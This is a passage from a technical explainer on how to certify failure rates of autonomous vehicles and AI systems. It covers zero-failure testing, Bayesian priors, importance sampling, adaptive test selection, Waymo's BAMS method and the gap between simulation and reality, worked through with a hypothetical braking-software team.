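Dejavu also covers an unlimited series of updates. Tangri and Calliess allow a 7.5 percent risk that at least one update breaks the safety limit, plus 2.5 percent for the first controller. The simplest schedule divides the 7.5 percent among successive tests in fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to one. Dejavu wastes less of this risk budget by passing a successful test's share on to the next test.

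The braking team could split a 5 percent risk in the same way across successive versions of its software. With a failure-rate limit of 1 percent, the first version would need 368 clean runs, the second 477 and the third 546, compared with 299 for a single test that used the full 5 percent. The chance of ever passing a version whose failure rate is above the limit would stay at or below 5 percent, however many versions the team tested.

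Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, including a running robot with a speed limit. The "real" environments were also simulations, and they deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. Over 20 repeats per task, Dejavu met its guarantee and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly in the real environment earned the most but often broke the limit. Twenty repeats are few for checking such a guarantee, since even with no violations they would show only that the risk is below about 14 percent.

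The guarantee assumes independent recordings, unchanging conditions and a known cap on the reweighting. The method also needs a lot of data, which Tangri and Calliess call its main limitation. When the costs are noisy, halving a candidate's distance below the safety limit multiplies the number of recordings needed by about four.

### How prior confidence changes the number

The tests so far don't use what engineers knew before the first run. A Bayesian tester can include this knowledge, but needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify a prior in that much detail, and when the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

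Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal, ε. The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least favourable conclusion. For clean runs, this prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the claimed limit p, where a bad system is hardest to detect. The confidence after n clean runs is

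θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that autonomous vehicles cause no more fatalities per mile than human drivers. The human rate in the United States was about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In both columns of the table, the goal is 100 times better than the limit.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean runs for a limit of 1% | Fatality-free miles to match human drivers |
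|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76 | 69 million |
| 50% | 296 | 273 million |
| 10% | 517 | 476 million |
| Standard test, no prior | 299 | 275 million |

A team that began with 95 percent confidence would need no runs, so the source of the prior matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the track record of similar systems and on checks of simple safety subsystems, such as one that only brings the car to a stop. Betschinske and colleagues reply that no standard method exists for turning such knowledge into a prior, and that even small software changes can make experience with an older system misleading. Until such a method exists, they recommend a uniform prior. A uniform prior is safer for the braking team, which has no comparable systems to draw on.

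A failure also adds more to the required mileage when the prior is strong. To show a rate below 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method needs 3.88 billion, even with 90 percent prior confidence. In the worst case, a vehicle that meets the goal is now almost perfect. A fatality would then be nearly impossible, so seeing one is strong evidence that the vehicle doesn't meet the goal.

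In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them conservatively. The braking team should therefore record late braking and needless braking separately from the start.

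### What survives a software change

After every repair, the assessor has to decide whether the old runs still count. Zhao and colleagues base this decision on a second number, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that support the claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. With 99 percent confidence, it needs about 19 million, and with 80 percent, about 170 million. For the braking team, with 76 clean runs on the old version and a limit of 1 percent, the same formula gives 0, 20 and 192 further runs at those three confidence levels.

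The last figure is higher than the 76 runs the old version needed from scratch. The team began with 90 percent confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but for the new version it has only a weaker claim based on a comparison with the old. If the team can justify the original 90 percent for the new version directly, starting from scratch takes fewer runs.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, 1993) point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only apparent way to rule out a new fault is to run the repaired software for a long time. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their stopping rules don't account for this possibility.

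The team can rerun old scenarios on the new version to catch new faults. But if engineers used those scenarios to guide the repair, passes on them will overstate how reliable the software is in other scenarios, so a new failure-rate claim needs new random draws. Under a similar restriction in Dejavu, nobody may train or choose a candidate using the recordings that will be used to certify it.

### Very low failure rates

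Some systems have failure-rate limits far too low to verify with any of these budgets. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That target is reasonable, since at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system then has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. An even chance of lasting a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Ten thousand simulators running ten times faster than real time could finish in 14 months, but the result would be meaningful only if they reproduced such rare events at the right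 frequency.

Finding and repairing faults doesn't close the gap either. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of a military-style command and control system under test, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, likewise conclude that models of this improvement can't remove the need for excessive testing.

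Another proposal is to have separate teams write versions of the same software and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would rarely fail together. Experiments have found much smaller gains than independence would predict, partly because inputs that are hard for one team's program tend to be hard for the others.

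A development method's good track record adds only limited confidence in its next system. If the method has produced five successful systems out of five, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the sixth succeeds is 6/7, or 86 percent. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining such a record with long failure-free testing gives more confidence than either alone, but they judge the gain far too small for ultra-high reliability requirements. The figures from Zhao and colleagues fit this judgement. Prior confidence of 90 percent cut the required miles by a factor of four, while the shortfall for aircraft software is several orders of magnitude.

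Developers can make a smaller claim and expand it in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a limited deployment supports a prediction for only a short period, and safe operation during that period supports a prediction for the next. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 19,000 hours without failure has a 95 percent chance of running another 1,000 without failure. The fleet can start with a few vehicles and add more as its record grows. However, earlier tests have not ruled out the risk to people around those first vehicles.

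## Can adaptively chosen tests support a failure-rate claim?

The 299 clean runs that support a 1 percent failure-rate claim have to be random draws from the operating distribution. After months of testing, a team also has many runs that a search program chose because they looked dangerous, and the team would like to count those too.

The share of adaptively chosen tests that fail isn't a direct estimate of the failure rate in use, because a program that seeks failures encounters them far more often than the system would in use, as happened in the runway-detector test by Moss and colleagues. Some search methods aren't designed to estimate a rate. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), for example, aims only to reveal diverse failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises other studies for reporting failure rates without evidence that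 these reflect real-world outcomes.

### Reweighting 300 runs

Suppose 1 percent of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain at night, but the braking team uses half of its 300 runs to test that condition. The team draws scenarios at random within each condition.

| Condition | Share of operation | Runs | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
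| Heavy rain at night | 1% | 150 | 15 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 99% | 150 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The raw failure rate is 15/300, or 5 percent. Weighting each condition by its share of operation gives 0.01 × 15/150 + 0.99 × 0/150, or 0.1 percent.

The usual formula gives this estimate a standard error of only 0.024 percentage points, which understates the uncertainty because the formula assigns none to a condition without failures. By the zero-failure calculation, 150 clean runs show with 95 percent confidence only that the ordinary failure rate is below about 2 percent. If that rate were 1 percent, there would still be a 22 percent chance that all 150 runs pass. The car's overall failure rate would then be about 1.1 percent, eleven times the estimate.

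To bound the overall rate, the team can split the 5 percent risk of error equally between the two conditions. The upper bounds are then 2.4 percent for ordinary conditions and 16 percent for heavy rain at night, which combine to about 2.6 percent. Nearly all of the combined bound comes from ordinary conditions, so more runs in the rain would hardly lower it. If the team had instead drawn all 300 runs at random and seen no failures, the upper bound would be 1 percent. A car with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would complete 300 random runs without a failure 74 percent of the time.

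The 150 rainy runs measure a known problem's contribution to the overall rate much better than random draws do. They estimate the 0.1 percent contribution with a relative error of about 24 percent, and random draws would need about 16,600 runs to match that.

These results depend on drawing scenarios at random within each condition. If a search program had picked the most dangerous rainy scenarios, the 10 percent figure would overstate the failure rate in rain, and weighting by each condition's share of operation couldn't correct it.

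### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual scenarios. The tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution q, which favours likely failures, and weights each failure by how much more or less often the scenario occurs in operation. With p for the operating distribution and N runs, the estimate is

P̂ = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs x that failed

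In the example, a rainy run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and an ordinary run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The 15 rainy failures therefore give an estimated failure rate of 15 × 0.02/300, or 0.1 percent. A single failure in ordinary conditions would add 0.66 percentage points and raise the estimate more than sevenfold.

Corso and colleagues explain that the ideal proposal distribution draws only failing scenarios, in proportion to how often they occur. It would give the exact failure probability with no variance, but building it requires already knowing that probability and every failing scenario. Practical methods get closer to it in stages.

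One of these is the cross-entropy method, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied to language models solving school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They varied the names and numbers in each problem to make about 100,000 versions. Their program draws some versions, checks which ones the model gets wrong, and raises the probability of the names and numbers in those versions before drawing again. This works when failures share a cause. On one problem, about 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

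The largest saving over uniform sampling was 156-fold, but others were much smaller. For another model, the saving was about fourfold when the model answered each question four times and took the majority answer, and 16-fold with sixteen answers. The saving grew because voting removes random mistakes and leaves systematic ones. Kim and colleagues excluded cases with too few failures for a reliable estimate. Their program also learns nothing from a round without failures, so the savings don't carry over to a system that almost never fails.

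Multilevel splitting avoids this difficulty by using near misses. Suppose 10 percent of random runs have a gap below 3 metres. The program varies those runs, and 10 percent of the variations have a gap below 1 metre. It then varies these, and 10 percent collide. The estimated collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, even if none of the original random runs collided. In driving simulations, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) found that splitting beat random sampling for events rarer than about one in 1,000. Adding a learned proposal distribution produced about a thousand times as many failures as random sampling and cut the variance about a hundredfold.

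### Recording the probabilities

To weight the runs, the team needs the probability with which the program chose each one. A program that always runs the highest-scoring scenario gives every other scenario a probability of zero, so nobody can turn its log into a failure rate. The team has to build some randomness into the selection from the start.

*Active Testing* (2021) does this for a fixed pool of N tests, from which the tester runs M without repeats. It uses weights from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). If the program chose the m-th test with probability q_m from those remaining, its weight is

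v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1]

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed tests' weights divided by M, the number of tests run. Suppose the tester runs 10 tests from a pool of 100. Under uniform selection, each test would have a 1 percent chance of being chosen first. If the first test instead had a 5 percent chance, its weight is 0.27. If it had a 0.2 percent chance, its weight is 4.6. When the tester runs the whole pool, every weight is 1 because there is no selection bias to correct.

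In 1,000 repeated trials, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) found that selecting tests unevenly without these weights gave biased estimates. With the weights, the bias was close to zero.

### Missing a failing region

An unbiased method can still give the wrong answer almost every time. Suppose the car has two faults. It collides in heavy rain in 0.1 percent of encounters and brakes needlessly for reflections in 0.5 percent, so its true failure rate is 0.6 percent. The program has adapted only to the rain fault, and it draws a failing reflection scenario once in 10,000 runs.

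In 300 runs, there is a 97 percent chance that no such scenario appears, in which case the team reports a rate of about 0.1 percent. In most of the remaining cases, one appears with a weight of 0.005/0.0001 = 50, and the estimate rises to about 17 percent. Averaged over many repeats, the estimate is the correct 0.6 percent, but a team that runs the test once will nearly always underestimate the rate by a factor of six.

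Corso and colleagues list large weights as a sign of a poor proposal distribution, but the team would see a large weight here only if it drew one of the missing scenarios. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that general-purpose methods can therefore seriously underestimate a failure rate while passing the standard checks.

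Kim and colleagues partly remedy this by mixing draws from the operating distribution into the proposal. If one run in ten is such a draw, no weight can exceed 10, which limits the size of the jumps. In the example, the chance of drawing a failing reflection scenario in 300 runs rises from 3 to 16 percent, so the team would still usually miss the fault.

Arief and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around all the failures and some safe scenarios, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a scenario falls inside it. A poor network makes the bound too high but not too low. The guarantee requires that making a condition more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. That may hold for rain but may not for reflections, since a camera could mistake a faint reflection for a pedestrian and correctly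 ignore a bright one. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) gives up the upper bound for a less conservative estimate, which needed 43 times fewer samples than random testing to reach a relative error of 10 percent.

### Hard tasks for AI agents

Developers of AI agents face the same choice when their budget is too small to run a whole benchmark. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a subset of tasks on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks mostly involve fixing reported bugs in real software. Each method ranked the tasks before the agent ran any of them, so the selection wasn't adaptive.

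The method that found the most failures there asked a language model to rate each task's difficulty on five factors, then picked the hardest tasks. Category Partition sorted tasks by features such as software project and description length, then took one from each category in turn. The table shows medians for 13 agents that each ran 100 tasks.

| Selection method | Failures found | Error in estimated success rate | Cost of runs |
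|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | 3.3 points | $45 |
| Category Partition | 29.0 | 1.8 points | $47 |
| Hardest tasks | 53.0 | 25.8 points | $80 |

Choosing hard tasks found almost twice as many failures but made a typical agent's success rate look like 47 percent instead of 73 percent. Hard tasks also cost more to run. Based on these medians, testing found 0.66 failures per dollar with the hardest tasks and 0.61 with random ones. Rating the tasks cost another $8, which removes the advantage for a developer testing one agent, although the ratings can be reused for later agents.

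Category Partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on a set of programming-contest problems its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. It takes the longest tasks in each category first, so the other tasks can never be selected and no weighting can correct the result. A developer couldn't tell from the 100 results whether the error was 1.8 points or 13.8. With random selection, the usual sampling formula predicts a typical error of about 3.2 points for this benchmark, close to the 3.3 that Asgari and colleagues observed.

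### Reweighting on models of code

These agent estimates were plain averages. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested methods that use weights. The replication study covers 17 language models that classify code, for example by whether it contains a security flaw. The table gives results for nine models that look for technical debt, meaning shortcuts in code that make it harder to maintain. Each method selected 200 items. All the methods except random selection used the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, since a small gap suggests a doubtful answer.

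| Method | Failures found | Error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.8 | 3.4 points |
| KCenterHT: random draws within groups of similar risk | 79.9 | 2.9 points |
| SUPS: favours risky items, may repeat them | 89.1 | 3.3 points |
| DeepEST: adapts to the items already selected | 101.9 | 8.1 points |
| RHC-S: favours risky items, never repeats them | 101.8 | 10.5 points |

DeepEST and RHC-S found the most failures, but their accuracy estimates were much worse than those from random selection, even after reweighting. A likely reason is that models sometimes make mistakes with high confidence. A method that favours low-confidence answers seldom selects these mistakes, so any it does select get a large weight.

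KCenterHT weights each group by its size, as the braking team did with rain. It estimated accuracy slightly better than random selection but found no more failures. SUPS found 12 percent more failures than random selection with about the same error, so a mild preference for risky items can reveal more failures without making the estimate less accurate. The conflict between finding failures and estimating accuracy was sharper for models that detect duplicated code. There, RHC-S found 91.5 failures with an error of 11.1 points, while random selection found 40.6 with an error of 2.5 points.

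### Holding back random runs

The simplest way to keep a search from distorting the estimated failure rate is to reserve part of the budget for random draws and calculate the rate only from those. The search can then be as greedy as the team likes, and nobody has to record the probability of choosing each test. However, the bound is weaker because only the random draws count toward it.

| Search runs | Random runs | 95% upper bound if every random run passes |
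|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 150 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 250 | 50 | 5.8% |

The team must fix the random sample before seeing any results. If it later moved a failing random run to the search group, or counted a passing search run as random, the bound would no longer hold. The search may find a collision that occurs once in 2,000 encounters even though all 150 random runs pass. These results are consistent, and the team should report both.

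A separate sample does not use what the team learned from the search about where the car fails. The team can use some of that information by sorting scenarios into groups based on the search results, drawing fresh random runs from each group, and weighting the runs by the group's share of operation. The team still needs enough runs in the groups that look safe.

### Waymo's method for both aims

The self-driving car company Waymo needs a failure rate to judge each software release, and it also needs a list of failures to repair. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, by Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, describes a method called BAMS that produces both.

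The researchers tested it on 44,911 recorded driving segments. For each segment, a simulator had produced 32 versions of what might happen next. The safety score is based on the time to collision, which is how soon two road users would hit each other if they kept moving as they were. The researchers took the lowest time to collision in each version, then the 25th percentile of those 32 values. They counted a score of 0.43 or less as an adverse event, which made 1 percent of the segments, or about 449, adverse.

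BAMS describes each segment by 12 numbers and fits a Gaussian process to the scores. The model gives each segment a probability p(x) of being adverse, by the same formula as for the braking margins but with a threshold of 0.43 instead of zero. Its estimate of the failure rate is the average of p(x) over all segments. To choose runs, BAMS uses the point variance h(x) = p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is largest when p(x) is one half. The acquisition function J is the average point variance that the model expects to remain after a proposed set of runs:

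J = average over all segments of the expected h(x) after the runs

BAMS picks runs that minimize J, which Sinha and colleagues prove is an upper limit on the expected variance of the model's rate estimate. Calculating the variance itself would require comparing about a billion pairs of segments.

The rule favours unfamiliar situations that resemble many others. If one run settled 100 similar segments, each with a 30 percent chance of being adverse, it would remove 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 units of point variance. A run that settled five segments, each with a 50 percent chance, would remove only 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 units.

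BAMS can also use a cheaper simulator. The full one runs all 32 versions and costs 1 unit, while the cheap one runs five and costs 5/32, or 0.16. The model treats the cheap score as the full score plus an error, whose pattern it learns from the runs. BAMS then picks the combination of segment and simulator with the largest

(J without the run − J with the run) / cost

so the cheap run wins if it lowers J by more than 16 percent as much as the full run would.

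The procedure in the test was:

1. Spend 20 units on random segments and fit the model.
2. Spend 15 units on segments that BAMS chooses, refit the model, and repeat once.
3. Draw 2,246 segments with probability proportional to p(x)^2.5, run them in the full simulator, and calculate the failure rate by importance sampling.

The reported rate comes from the third step, so errors in the model don't bias it, though they can increase its variance. The researchers repeated this step 200 times.

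| Method | Adverse segments found | Relative variance of rate × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 51.1% | 0.85 |
| BAMS, full simulator only | 38.8% | 0.97 |
| Same model and simulators, random training segments | 46.0% | 1.43 |
| Cross-entropy method | 9.6% | 4.43 |
| Importance sampling by predicted difficulty | 5.1% | 5.40 |
| Monte Carlo | 4.8% | 13.5 |

BAMS found about ten times as many adverse segments as Monte Carlo or importance sampling by difficulty. Sinha and colleagues report variances 15 and 6 times smaller, which makes the intervals about 4 and 2.5 times narrower, because an interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance. Most of the extra discoveries came from having a surrogate model at all, since a model trained on random segments found 46 percent.

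The 15-fold figure probably overstates the gain over ordinary random testing. For 2,246 plain random draws and a failure rate of 1 percent, the binomial formula gives a relative variance of 4.4 on the table's scale, while the table lists 13.5 for the Monte Carlo baseline. That baseline gave segments random scores and sampled according to them, which would add unnecessary variance. BAMS's variance is about one-fifth of 4.4. Neither the cross-entropy method nor importance sampling by difficulty had a variance below 4.4. Sinha and colleagues note that the cross-entropy method tends to sample only some of the failing regions.

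BAMS also finds fewer adverse segments than it could, in order to get a valid rate. If Waymo had run the 2,246 segments with the highest p(x), it would have found about 80 percent of the adverse ones. Waymo instead drew the 2,246 at random, which found 51 percent but gave every segment some chance of selection.

A segment that the model rates at 1 percent is about 18,000 times less likely to be drawn than one it rates at 50 percent, so a failure there would carry a very large weight. This caused few problems in the test, but the researchers knew the outcome of every segment and used the same dataset to choose the exponent of 2.5. A team testing new software wouldn't know the outcomes, so it couldn't check whether the weights were causing problems or whether the exponent was suitable. BAMS also needs a numerical safety score so that the model can learn from near misses, because 20 random segments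 have only an 18 percent chance of including an adverse event.

### What the braking team could do

With 300 runs and a target failure rate of 1 percent, the braking team needs almost all of its runs for random draws, so any search needs a separate budget. Reweighting suits a narrower question, such as whether the rainy collision is common enough to delay the release.

A method like BAMS would suit the team if it had a large collection of recorded encounters and wanted to estimate a failure rate of around 1 percent. If the accuracy of Waymo's test scaled down to 300 runs in the usual way, using 50 runs to train the model and 250 weighted runs would give a standard error of about 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for 300 random draws. But a surrogate for the braking system might be worse than Waymo's, and the team wouldn't know which regions it had missed.

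It could guard against this by making 50 of the 250 runs plain random draws, which would keep every weight at or below 5. Those 50 runs would also help check the rest. If the weighted estimate were 0.1 percent and two of the 50 failed, the team should suspect a missed region, because a system with that failure rate has only about a 1 in 800 chance of failing two or more of 50 random runs.

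## How far can simulated evidence be trusted?

Random draws and weights correct for how a team chose its scenarios, but the team must still assume that each simulated pass or failure matches what the car would do on a real street. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this assumption can fail. A simulator can raise false alarms, which are failures that would not happen in reality, or create false confidence by not reproducing failures that would. Even if the simulator gets every run right, the team can introduce a third error by drawing a mix of scenarios that doesn't match the car's operating distribution.

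### What more runs leave unchanged

Suppose someone could repeat 1,000 of the braking team's random encounters on a real street with the same car.

| | Fails on the street | Passes on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 2 |
| Passes in simulation | 8 | 986 |

The car's real failure rate is 1.2 percent, but its simulated rate is 0.6 percent. With 300 runs, the standard error of the simulated rate is 0.45 percentage points. With 30,000 runs, it falls to 0.045 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.69 percent. The extra runs narrow the interval around the wrong rate, so the team would now pass a car that breaks the 1 percent limit.

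The two kinds of error can also cancel. With eight false alarms instead of two, the simulated failure rate would exactly match the real one, yet two-thirds of the simulated failures would be artefacts and two-thirds of the real failures would still be missing. Comparing overall rates is therefore a weak check on a simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that report the full table and separate routine scenarios from those near the pass/fail boundary.

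An error in the operating distribution is sometimes easier to repair. The team's reweighted estimate of 0.1 percent assumed that heavy rain at night makes up 1 percent of encounters. If the true share is 3 percent, the team can correct the estimate to 0.3 percent by changing the weights, without any new runs. It can't do this for a condition it never simulated, such as snow.

Repeating a scenario shows how much its result varies within the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that repeats don't remove a systematic modelling error, and that tests that share such an error aren't independent evidence. If the simulator gives wet roads too much grip, every rainy run will make the car look better than it is.

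A review covered 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, 179 of which tried to reduce it. Only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Improving one part of a simulator may not make its test results more accurate. For example, a more realistic camera image may not change how the car drives. If the car stops just short of a pedestrian, a small timing error can turn a pass into a collision.

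### Why a search finds simulator faults

A program that searches for danger cannot distinguish a dangerous situation from a faulty simulation of a safe one. Suppose a rendering fault sometimes removes the pedestrian from the simulated camera image. The car never brakes and hits the pedestrian at its full 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. The danger score used earlier, half the impact speed, is 5.6 for this run but only 3 for the genuine collision at 6 metres per second. An evolutionary search would therefore generate new scenarios from the faulty run first.

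Random sampling would trigger a simulator fault only as often as the conditions that cause it occur, but a search for failures can spend most of its budget on those conditions. Rewarding novelty doesn't prevent this, because the first vanishing pedestrian counts as a new kind of failure. WM-Cov's penalty for suspected artefacts helps only if the tester can recognise them.

A simulator can also miss a real danger. If it shows a comfortable stop where the real car would collide, the search program discards the scenario and looks for failures elsewhere.

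### Repeating failures in several simulators

One response is to look for failures that occur in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) shows why this might help. On one 70-metre road with three curves, the same lane-keeping program stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

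The MultiSim tool runs every road in two simulators during the search. It scores each road on the car's greatest distance from the lane centre in each simulator, the difference between those distances (smaller is better), and how much the road differs from earlier ones. The car fails if it strays more than 2.2 metres from the centre. A road where it strays 2.5 metres in one simulator and 2.4 in the other does well on all three distance scores. If it strays 2.9 metres in the first simulator and 0.6 in the second, the road does well only on the first of those scores, and the failure may come from a fault in the first simulator.

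The researchers tested three lane-keeping programs with every pairing of three simulators. They reran a sample of the failures five times in the third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 70 percent of MultiSim's failures were valid. An earlier method, which searches in two simulators separately and then swaps the results, reached 65 percent, and searching in one simulator reached 47 percent.

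The comparison somewhat favours MultiSim, because failures from a single simulator had to recur in all five repeats in each of the other two simulators. A failure that recurs in 90 percent of repeats has a 59 percent chance of recurring in all five repeats, but only a 35 percent chance of recurring in all ten.

The best pair of simulators also depended on the program. BeamNG with Donkey gave 99 and 98 percent valid failures for two of the programs. For the third, TCP, it gave only 25 percent, while BeamNG with Udacity gave 80 percent. A team testing a new program wouldn't know in advance which pair to use.

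Running every road twice also takes time. For one program, DAVE-2, single-simulator searches found their first valid failure after 22 to 26 percent of the time budget, compared with 35 to 56 percent for MultiSim. For TCP, MultiSim was faster, at 31 to 41 percent compared with 59 to 80 percent for the single-simulator searches, although most of those differences were not statistically significant.

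"Valid" here means that three simulators agree. Nobody tested a real car on the roads, and simulators can share mistakes. Udacity and Donkey, for example, both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. An ensemble also cannot find failures that none of its simulators can produce, and it may discard real ones. If one simulator reproduces 80 percent of real failures and another independently reproduces 70 percent, requiring both to agree keeps only 56 percent of them.

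### When is a cheap simulator enough?

SimFusion, the tool tried earlier on a pedestrian crossing, uses two simulators to save time. It runs each scenario in only one of them, and learns when the choice is unlikely to affect the verdict:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both the cheap and the detailed simulator, and record whether the verdicts agree.
2. Train a classifier to predict the probability of agreement from a scenario's settings.
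3. Choose a threshold for that probability.
4. During the search, run a scenario in the cheap simulator if its predicted probability of agreement is above the threshold, and in the detailed one otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.9, the braking team might send a test with a slow pedestrian in daylight (predicted 0.97) to the simple simulator, and a test on a wet road at night (predicted 0.6) to the detailed one. The simple simulator gives the car the pedestrian's true position, so it can never show the car braking for a reflection.

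Sorokin and colleagues consider a disagreement between simulators more serious when only the detailed one shows a failure, because the search would miss that failure. Yet they set the threshold for trusting the faster simulator with the Youden index, which gives equal weight to trusting it wrongly and using the detailed one needlessly. A team that shares their concern could set a higher threshold and accept a slower search.

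The evaluation of SimFusion covered two driving systems and three scenarios, with six repeats of each set-up. On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, counting only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. It also made 31 percent fewer runs of the detailed simulator. Compared with a search that used a surrogate model to save runs, it found 1.6 times as many failures. Choosing between the simulators at random did not produce the same gains, so the classifier's predictions contributed to those gains.

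The time saved depends on how much faster the less detailed simulator is. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the detailed one in the pedestrian scenario and four times as fast in a motorway lane change. If 60 percent of scenarios go to the faster simulator at 1.8 times the speed, the average run takes 0.4 + 0.6/1.8 = 0.73 of the detailed time, so the team can do about 1.4 times as many runs in the same time. However, the classifier needs its paired runs first, and these could use up much of a 300-run budget.

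SimFusion treats the detailed simulator's results as correct, so a failure that occurs only in that simulator still counts as a successful find. Waymo's BAMS likewise uses a low-compute simulator to predict the results of a fuller one.

### Correcting the simulator with target tests

Paired-system testing spends a small budget on the system of real interest, called the target, and uses a cheaper stand-in, called the proxy, to decide where. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* first trains a surrogate model on the target results so far. To predict the danger of a new scenario, it takes n similar scenarios for which it has both surrogate predictions and proxy results, plus k further proxy results nearby. The estimate is

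μ = (average surrogate prediction) + β × (average of the k further proxy results − average of the n paired proxy results)

where β depends on how closely the proxy follows the surrogate's predictions of the target. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average danger of 0.30, the paired proxy results average 0.50, and the further ones average 0.60. With β = 0.72, the estimate rises to 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.10 = 0.37. If proxy and prediction are unrelated, β is zero and the proxy has no influence.

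This formula comes from control variates, a standard way to make an estimate more precise by using a related measurement that is easier to obtain. Here the first term uses predictions instead of the usual real target measurements, so the surrogate's errors can carry over into the estimate.

In each round, the program picks the candidates least like the scenarios already tested and keeps those whose estimated danger is above a threshold. It then sorts these into groups, runs one from the middle of each group on the target, and refits the surrogate.

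The researchers tried this on four tasks:

| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's route through traffic | Replay of recorded driving | Simulation in which the planner's actions affect what follows |
| Grasping objects with a robot arm | One simulator | Another simulator with different visual settings |
| Walking at a commanded speed | Simulated four-legged robot | Real four-legged robot |
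| Detecting vehicles in images | Synthetic copies of street scenes | Real recorded images |

In the best case, the method found twice as many target failures as random sampling and active-learning methods. It also found severe failures that the others missed. Of the targets in the four tasks, only the walking robot acted in the physical world. Two of the others were themselves simulations, and the system in the image task only processed recordings.

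Finding real failures this way takes far fewer real tests than proving that the simulator misses none. Suppose the braking team randomly selects encounters that passed in simulation and repeats them on a test track. If all 30 track tests pass, the team can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 9.5 percent of such encounters would fail on the track. Getting that figure below 1 percent takes 299 track tests without a failure. If the team instead ran 299 randomly drawn encounters on the track and none failed, it could support its 1 percent claim without the simulator.

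Control variates can reduce the number of real tests needed to estimate an average. If simulated and real stopping gaps have a correlation of 0.9 and the team can run as many simulations as it needs, 19 real tests estimate the average gap as precisely as 100 would without the simulator. Estimating how often a rare collision happens is harder, because the team needs to see some real collisions before it can measure how well the simulator predicts them.

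### A simulated city for an AI agent

A simulated test of an AI agent that deals with people needs simulated people, and a language model can play them. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) based such a test on a real project. In October 2026 they had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol direct two human workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. They gave it 7,000 Egyptian pounds and asked it to build as many USB desk lamps as possible, and it built two. They then used the messages to simulate the first two shifts, with another copy of Sol playing the workers, the shops and the city.

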